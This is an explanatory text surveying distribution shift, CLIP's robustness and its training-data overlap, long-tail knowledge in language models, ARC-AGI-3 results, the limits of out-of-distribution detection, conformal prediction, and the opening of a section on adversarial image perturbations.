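Other test sets differ more from ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the same categories, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects at odd angles against random backgrounds. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), classifiers trained on ImageNet typically lose more than half their accuracy on test sets like these.

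Even so, models that are more accurate on old data are usually more accurate on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between the two across many model designs and training set sizes, and for several kinds of shift, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this pattern, since it only limits how large the error can get. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from new hospitals, so accuracy on old data is a less reliable guide in those cases.

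### Effective robustness

If accuracies lie on a line, a higher score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f))$$

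Here $\beta$ is the trend fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the old data and 75% on the new, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new data, but the line from the Flickr experiment predicts 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is $+6.4$ and $-3.7$ points.

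A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate. Models trained on deliberately attacked images were 6.7 points above the trend on a test with neighbouring video frames, but this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. The models were above the trend mainly because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so much.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most methods for making models robust did not help with natural shifts, in which the photographs are unaltered but were collected in a different way. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were small, at most 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Quantity alone was not enough, since one model trained on Google's collection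 of 300 million images gained 1.1 points and another lost 0.23.

### CLIP

The first large gains came with CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to give matching pictures and captions similar internal representations and mismatched ones different representations. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a payphone", and CLIP picks the caption whose representation is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot use because the model needs no labelled examples for the task.

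Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75% on seven natural distribution shifts. On the second ImageNet test set, CLIP loses 6 points of accuracy, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which of them mattered for its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They could easily rule out dataset size, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

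To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with these captions, in the way CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with the usual category labels. The captions gave no advantage, and both models stayed near the ordinary ImageNet line. A second experiment used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures but no language model. A network learned first from the images alone, then from crude labels made by searching the captions for category names. It was about as accurate as CLIP trained on the same pictures. Further experiments gave little support to the wording of the captions at test time or to CLIP's loss function as causes. The remaining explanation was the variety of the training images. Language helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI use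 pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

Further training on ImageNet also shrinks CLIP's advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that the resulting models are less robust than the originals, though still more robust than models trained on ImageNet from the start.

### Were the unfamiliar pictures in the training data?

ImageNet's makers asked workers to leave out drawings, so sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained on it but not to one trained on the web. CLIP may therefore do well on sketches only because it trained on them. Two studies by largely the same team used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million web pictures with captions, and came to different conclusions.

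Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-copies but only 35% of those with no close match. The researchers then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, which took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% with the full set. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14%, so the removed images accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

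But deleting the sketches that look most like a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of a training set cleaned in the earlier way still consisted of renditions, which include drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a collection of 57 million photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. These are the accuracies of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

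| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The model trained only on photographs did slightly better on photographs than the model trained on the random sample, so the photographs themselves did not cause the drop. The 17.8% may even be too high. The filter was 98% precise on a validation set, so around a million of the 57 million images may not have been pure photographs.

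Adding more photographs did not close the gap either. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on equally large random samples. Increasing the number of photographs from 4 million to 57 million raised accuracy but hardly changed this ratio.

The two results are compatible. CLIP needs examples of a style, but not near-copies of the test image. It can apparently combine what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things to recognise a sketch of a dog, much as FourCastNet transferred what it learned about strong storms from one ocean basin to another. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Given this transfer, the 2024 paper seems to go too far in calling web-trained models' apparent generalisation an illusion, but the optimistic reading of CLIP's scores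 on sketches is no longer justified.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, a popular test made of photographs with added blur, noise, snow and similar defects, which are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to photographs in 16 broad categories, and tested 58 models on more than 130,000 images.

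To check that enough of each picture remained to recognise it, they took a large web-trained model and trained it further on 336,000 images with the same distortions. It had classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. This is its accuracy on the distorted ones, where guessing would give about 6%:

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
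| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace the whole image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitch | Strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |

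The gains, between 10 and 43 points, roughly measure how much worse the model performed because the distortions were unfamiliar. The measure is rough because, as Li and colleagues point out, the retrained model may have learned peculiar cues that work only for these distortions.

They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, over 11,400 trials. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better than the best person. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. These results support the optimistic view better than CLIP's scores on sketches do, because the distortions were probably absent from the training data.

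The comparison is imperfect because it uses the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people, and people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Models may also have used the background to guess the object. Li and colleagues measured how much the images that people got wrong overlapped with those that models got wrong, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. The values ranged from 0 to 0.4. So a person looking through odd pictures will not be good at guessing which ones a model gets wrong, even if the model scores higher.

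The variety of web data also doesn't help against everything. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models outside natural shifts. Scale has also done little to stop deliberate attacks on inputs.

### Rare facts in text

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, mostly from web pages, where a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that accuracy falls steeply as a fact becomes rarer in the training text. One cause is again the curse of rarity. Updates from more common material may also overwrite what little the model learned about a rare fact.

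A simplified calculation shows how far more data helps. Suppose there are a million facts, with the second most common mentioned half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that the most common fact has a million mentions and that a model needs 100 mentions to learn a fact. The model then learns the 10,000 most common facts. If users ask about facts in the same proportions, it can answer 68% of their questions. With ten times as much text, it learns 100,000 facts and can answer 84%. Users would notice the improvement, but the model still doesn't know 900,000 facts, and answering the remaining 16% of questions would take another tenfold increase in text.

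In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues studied 34 models, including CLIP and similar models, and five training sets. They found that accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in training. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the amount of data. The pattern remained when they controlled for similarity between training and test images. However, this is a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons, such as looking alike.

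The same caution applies to some of the studies in the survey. In one, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the question described the patient's signs, but doctors also find rare diseases hard to diagnose.

A model may also have learned a rare fact but fail to output it. Many chatbots choose each word at random from the most likely candidates and discard the rest. If the software keeps only the top 95% of probability, and common but wrong names together account for 96%, the right name, at 4%, will never appear. Badhe and colleagues also describe how fine-tuning can teach a model to give vague or generic answers to obscure questions. In such cases the failure comes from how developers use the model, and more training text would not necessarily fix it.

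### Rare tasks and rare answers

Frequency also affects tasks that need no rare facts. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked language models to decode simple ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 letters, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with shifts that are rare in web text.

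This is expected of a system that weighs evidence from the question against how common each answer is. Suppose the letters favour an unusual word over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as frequent in text. The model will then favour the common word by 10 to 1. Weighting answers by frequency usually helps, because it corrects typing errors and misheard words, but it goes wrong when the true answer is unusual.

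Rewording a familiar problem can have a similar effect. Badhe and colleagues describe tests in which models failed on reasoning problems written in African American Vernacular English but reliably solved the same problems in standardised English. Models also did worse with Indian-language messages typed in the Latin alphabet, even when they seemed to understand what the user wanted.

These results mostly concern older models. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. That should help with rare tasks, because a rare task often breaks down into common steps. For example, few web pages show how to decode a message whose letters have been shifted seven places, but counting seven places along the alphabet is easy. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy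 and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better when the answer was likely or the task was common, and it needed fewer steps in those cases.

As of 2024, reasoning reduced the effect of frequency but did not remove it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an old test cannot show how much of the effect remains.

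### ARC-AGI-3

The best recent evidence of progress on new tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. They resemble video games but come without instructions, so players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model at the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

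Scores rose very quickly, from 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July to 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a different harness, the software that passes each observation to the model and carries out its moves, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Instead of the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, this run used one with OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier events available to the model when it chooses its next move. This record matters because the game's rules are unknown, and a player who loses track of what earlier moves did has to discover it again.

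ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The 99.9% is still a real result, because customers also use models with software that manages their context. It means that much of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall on the standard harness came from poor handling of its own history, not from an inability to work out new rules. But the 99.9% cannot be compared with other models' standard scores, and the difference between it and 62.7% is not an improvement over time.

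The size of the jump since March is hard to interpret, because a moderate improvement in each decision can greatly increase the share of games finished. If a game takes 50 correct decisions in a row, a player who gets each one right 90% of the time will finish 0.5% of games, while one who gets each right 99% of the time will finish 61%. In practice, though, that kind of improvement is what makes a system useful.

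It is also harder than it was in March to be sure that the test is new to the model. ARC Prize does not publish the environments behind these scores, so a model is unlikely to have trained on their solutions. But developers now know what kind of test it is and can train models on thousands of similar games. Each test environment would then be new to the model, but the kind of environment would be familiar, like a sketch of a dog for a model that has trained on other sketches. The experiment with 57 million photographs settled that question for CLIP because the researchers controlled the training data, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. Its scores show that a model can now master individual games it has not seen before, which the models of March could hardly do. They don't show how it would handle a kind of problem that nobody had thought to train for, and ARC Prize does not claim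 that the model has general intelligence.

### How much of the tail remains

The case for scale is stronger than it was when the main evidence was CLIP's results on sketches. The best web-trained models can handle distortions that were probably absent from their training data, and reasoning models can solve a rare task by combining common steps. Developers can also add training examples for any weakness they discover. Since users mostly ask for common things, even a model that fails on most rare topics may satisfy nearly all users.

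Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that some inputs will remain out of reach however a developer trains or adjusts the model. For a set $\Theta$ of parameter settings that a developer could reach in practice, they define the inputs the model can handle as

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \text{some } \theta' \in \Theta \text{ has } \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)] \le \varepsilon\}$$

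where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. They claim that some inputs always fall outside this set. Examples are questions about events after training or about private documents, and calculations that require exact arithmetic on long numbers.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad to support that claim. It would count a parameter setting that happens to answer one question correctly, even if no training method would select it except by chance. Wang and colleagues concede that their argument is a sketch and that a rigorous version would need to define precisely which settings are feasible. The part about information is still convincing, because training cannot supply a fact that is missing from the data, such as yesterday's news when the data ends last year. The part about arithmetic is weaker because it rests largely on experiments with existing networks, which have kept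 improving.

One remedy is to let the system search for a document, run a calculator, split the problem into familiar parts or hand the question to a person, instead of answering from its parameters. This works well when the system lacks a fact that somebody has written down. It helps less with a flooded road or an unusual tumour, where the system may have no document to look up and little time. Each of these steps also takes time or money, so the system cannot do this for every input and has to recognise which ones are unfamiliar.

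## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and why detectors miss them

One way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is to estimate how probable each input is and set aside the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with generative models, which learn the distribution of their inputs. They trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they gave it photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen. The model rated the house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

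The usual measure is bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of values in an image (3,072 here) and lower means more probable. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model also assigned house numbers higher probability, and averaging five Glow models did not fix this. A model trained on house numbers, however, assigned CIFAR-10 photographs lower probability.

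### Why probable inputs can be unfamiliar

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 600 heads that almost every real run is one of them. A run of 1,000 heads would be a sign that somebody had swapped the coin, yet a detector that flags only improbable sequences would miss it.

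Images of a single flat colour resemble the run of heads. Glow rated them as the most probable of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension, although CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of objects. House numbers are a milder case. Their pixel values have about the same averages as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the gap in average log density (density is probability per unit of volume) between a new distribution $q$ and the training distribution $p^*$ when both have the same mean $x_0$:

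$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big]$$

The first factor is the curvature of the log density, which is negative near a peak. The second is the difference in spread, which is also negative because house numbers vary less. Their product is therefore positive, so the house numbers get the higher density. For a simplified version of Glow, this holds whatever parameter values the model learns.

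Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more general reason. The chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, and a model of the familiar data provides only the denominator. Improving that model can therefore make it a worse detector. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 ranks them from low to high, which is the best possible ranking in this case and gives an AUC of 0.921.

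### Three scores taken from a classifier

Most detectors instead use a classifier that the developer already has. For an input $x$, the classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities:

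$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The detector flags an input if $s(x)$ is below a threshold, which the developer usually sets so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this probability is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own, because it is often high for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can still work if the probability tends to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

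Softmax discards some information. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 give a largest probability of 98.7%, and so do scores of 5, 0 and 0, because only the differences between scores matter. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore used the energy, which also reflects the overall level of the scores:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second, and the detector flags inputs whose energy is too high. In one of the paper's examples, the largest probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

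A third score uses the features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ that the network computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary within a class. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, moving 5 units along the first adds 0.25 to $d$, while moving 5 units along the second adds 25.

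### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of classifier, the ReLU network, becomes more confident, not less, as inputs get further from its training data. A ReLU network is built from linear steps and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and in each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

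If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where the difference between two class scores grows linearly with $\alpha$. With two classes, a difference of 2 means a confidence of 88%. Ten times further out, the difference is about 20 and the confidence is about 99.9999998%. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical linear parts within a region.

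No threshold on the largest probability can detect these inputs. The energy may not detect them either, because it keeps falling as long as the highest class score keeps rising. However, the theorem does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on random noise, which made them less confident on unrelated kinds of images too.

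A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar input even when no values are extreme. If a network has learned to tell cats from trucks by the presence of fur, it is likely to classify a dog as a cat with high confidence.

### Results for near and far inputs

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" if they resemble the training classes, as a fox resembles a dog, and "far" if they don't, as with house numbers. These are results from Liu and colleagues for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on pictures that are mostly far from its ten classes. They show the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector missed when 5% of familiar ones set off a false alarm:

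| Unfamiliar pictures | Largest probability | Energy | Energy, after training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48.5% | 35.6% | 1.0% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 5.3% |
| Places | 59.5% | 40.1% | 9.0% |
| Average of six collections | 51.0% | 33.0% | 3.3% |

For the last column, they trained the classifier further on a large collection of web pictures, teaching it to give them a high energy. The results are strong, but later work found that they depend on which outliers are used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. In another test, training with outliers lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures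 of its own classes, because it had learned to give low confidence to anything unusual.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Across 14 larger models trained on ImageNet, detectors based on class scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average, again at a 5% false alarm rate. That average covers several kinds of unfamiliar pictures, not just those that resemble the training data.

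Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix this. The largest probability and the energy reflect how the classifier rates its known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the learned features are. None of them measures whether the input came from a different distribution. The classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows objects from several classes, and detectors based on class scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. These detectors also did no better than chance at picking out pictures of striped textures, because the classifier was as sure about the textures as about familiar photographs.

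To measure how much of the problem comes from the features, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar examples to learn from. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on web-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC on unfamiliar pictures that resembled the familiar ones. Real detectors did worse, mainly because they gave weight to features that don't help tell the two groups apart. Using only the relevant features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average in four smaller models, but features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection worse for others.

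Li and colleagues describe the remaining error as irreducible. This goes slightly too far, since a more flexible classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses. A detector that measures the wrong quantity can also still be useful, because that quantity is often correlated with the right one. The argument is strongest against the hope that more data of the familiar kind will solve the problem. One popular approach treats an input as unfamiliar when several plausible models disagree about it. As familiar data grows, fewer models remain plausible and they disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs are no less common.

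### When detection is possible in principle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They considered a family $H$ of classifiers and a set of situations, each with a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of unfamiliar inputs and a proportion in which the two occur. They called detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error available in $H$ at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

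If the set contains all possible situations, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where every classifier in $H$ flags the same inputs. The main obstacle is overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If the same picture could come from either one, the best decision depends on which source is more common in use, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

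Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if $H$ has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), every input would be flagged by some classifier in $H$, and classifiers in $H$ can accept arbitrarily many inputs as familiar. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7{,}400}$ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so no training set could come close to covering them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version, proves similar results for AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold.

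The theorems don't rule out detection under narrower assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. A detector can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. However, the number of examples needed can be enormous, since dividing each of 20 features into ten intervals gives $10^{20}$ cells to fill. The assumption also excludes unfamiliar inputs that are close to familiar ones, which cause the most trouble in practice.

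### Abstention and conformal prediction

Detection is useful only if the system then does something different, such as abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and handing the case to a person carries a loss of 0.1. The system should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least 90%. This rule is optimal if the system's probabilities are correct, but on unfamiliar inputs they often aren't.

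Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the probabilities are correct. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on and computes for each one how badly the model did, for instance $s_i = 1 - p(y_i\mid x_i)$. To be right 90% of the time with $n = 99$, the developer takes the 90th smallest of these values as the threshold $\hat{q}$. For a new input, the set contains every label that does at least as well:

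$$C(x) = \{y : 1 - p(y\mid x) \le \hat{q}\}$$

If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be large.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so, like average accuracy, it can hide complete failure on a rare kind of input. A doctor who sees a 90% guarantee may reasonably but wrongly assume that it applies to the unusual patient in front of them.

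Under distribution shift the proof fails, because the new value is no longer equally likely to have each rank. If no event's probability has changed by more than 5 percentage points, coverage is still at least 85%. A developer who knows exactly how the inputs have shifted can restore the 90% guarantee by weighting the examples to match the new distribution, as long as $P(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same. Suppose the 99 examples each have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 20. The new input then makes up 17% of the total weight. This exceeds the permitted error of 10%, so the set must include every label, which preserves the guarantee but gives no information about the answer. If the new input belongs to none of the known classes, even the full set omits the right answer.

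Conformal methods can also set a detector's threshold so that at most 5% of familiar inputs cause a false alarm. This guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, and it holds even for a detector that assigns scores at random.

### Language models that say "I don't know"

Text classifiers have the same problem as image classifiers. Li and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. They then tested detectors based on its uncertainty, set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar examples. Flagging examples at random at that rate would miss 95% of unfamiliar ones. The detectors missed over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection, SNLI, and over 92% from another, QNLI.

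The first result may be harmless, because SNLI involves the same task with different sentences, and BART's confident predictions may often have been correct. The second is more worrying, because QNLI involves a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its reply is also learned from training, and on unfamiliar questions it may be as unreliable as any other answer. Training can also encourage guessing, depending on how developers score answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains $p - 3(1-p)$ on average by guessing, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 75%. Training with this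 penalty could teach a model to abstain on questions like those in training, but it is less certain that the model would also abstain on a new kind of question.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of familiar ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

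$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are unfamiliar. The detector catches 95 and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. A filter that searches training data for poisoned examples has the same problem if those examples are as rare.

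The AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, this detector has an AUC of 0.99, which looks almost perfect. But if its threshold were raised until half the alarms were real, it would catch only about 21 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs.

A second detector with the same error rates could check every alarm from the first. If their errors were independent, about 90 real alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain. But two detectors that use the same network tend to make some of the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found that combining the largest probability with the Mahalanobis distance did not consistently beat using one of them alone.

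Whether 50,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If a second look costs 10 cents, checking every alarm costs about $5,000, or $53 for each unfamiliar input found. That is worth spending if missing one could mean missing a tumour. Checking all one million inputs would cost $100,000 and find only five more. The same detector would be a bad choice if each alarm made a car brake hard on a motorway, or if the alarms used up a small staff's time, as the robotaxis' requests for remote help did in San Francisco.

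A detector that is too weak to judge single inputs can still reveal a change that affects many of them. Suppose a hospital's detector usually flags about five of every 100 images, but flags about 40 of the first 100 from a new scanner. It misses most of the new images, but the hospital could notice the increase within a day and check whether its classifier's thresholds still work. Counting alarms doesn't help with a single flooded road, because there is only one input to judge.

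## Image classifiers and small deliberate changes to the input

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an ordinary photograph with high confidence by changing it so slightly that it looks the same to a person. Such changes can be much harder to spot than an unfamiliar object. If a classifier was trained only on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, anyone who knew that would immediately see that a photograph of a dog is a problem.

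Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps the pixel values in the valid range. The search works much like training, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the network's parameters.

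A search for small changes that would make a network misclassify an image succeeded on every image tested, in every network. In one randomly chosen set of photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich", although the average change in brightness was only about 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

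An image altered to fool one network often fools others too. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, while stronger random noise caused no errors. An attacker who cannot inspect a company's model can therefore build a similar one, alter images to fool it, and try those images on the company's model.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Researchers first suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they are so nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w\cdot x$, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The score moves furthest if every change has the same sign as its weight:

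$$\max_{|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

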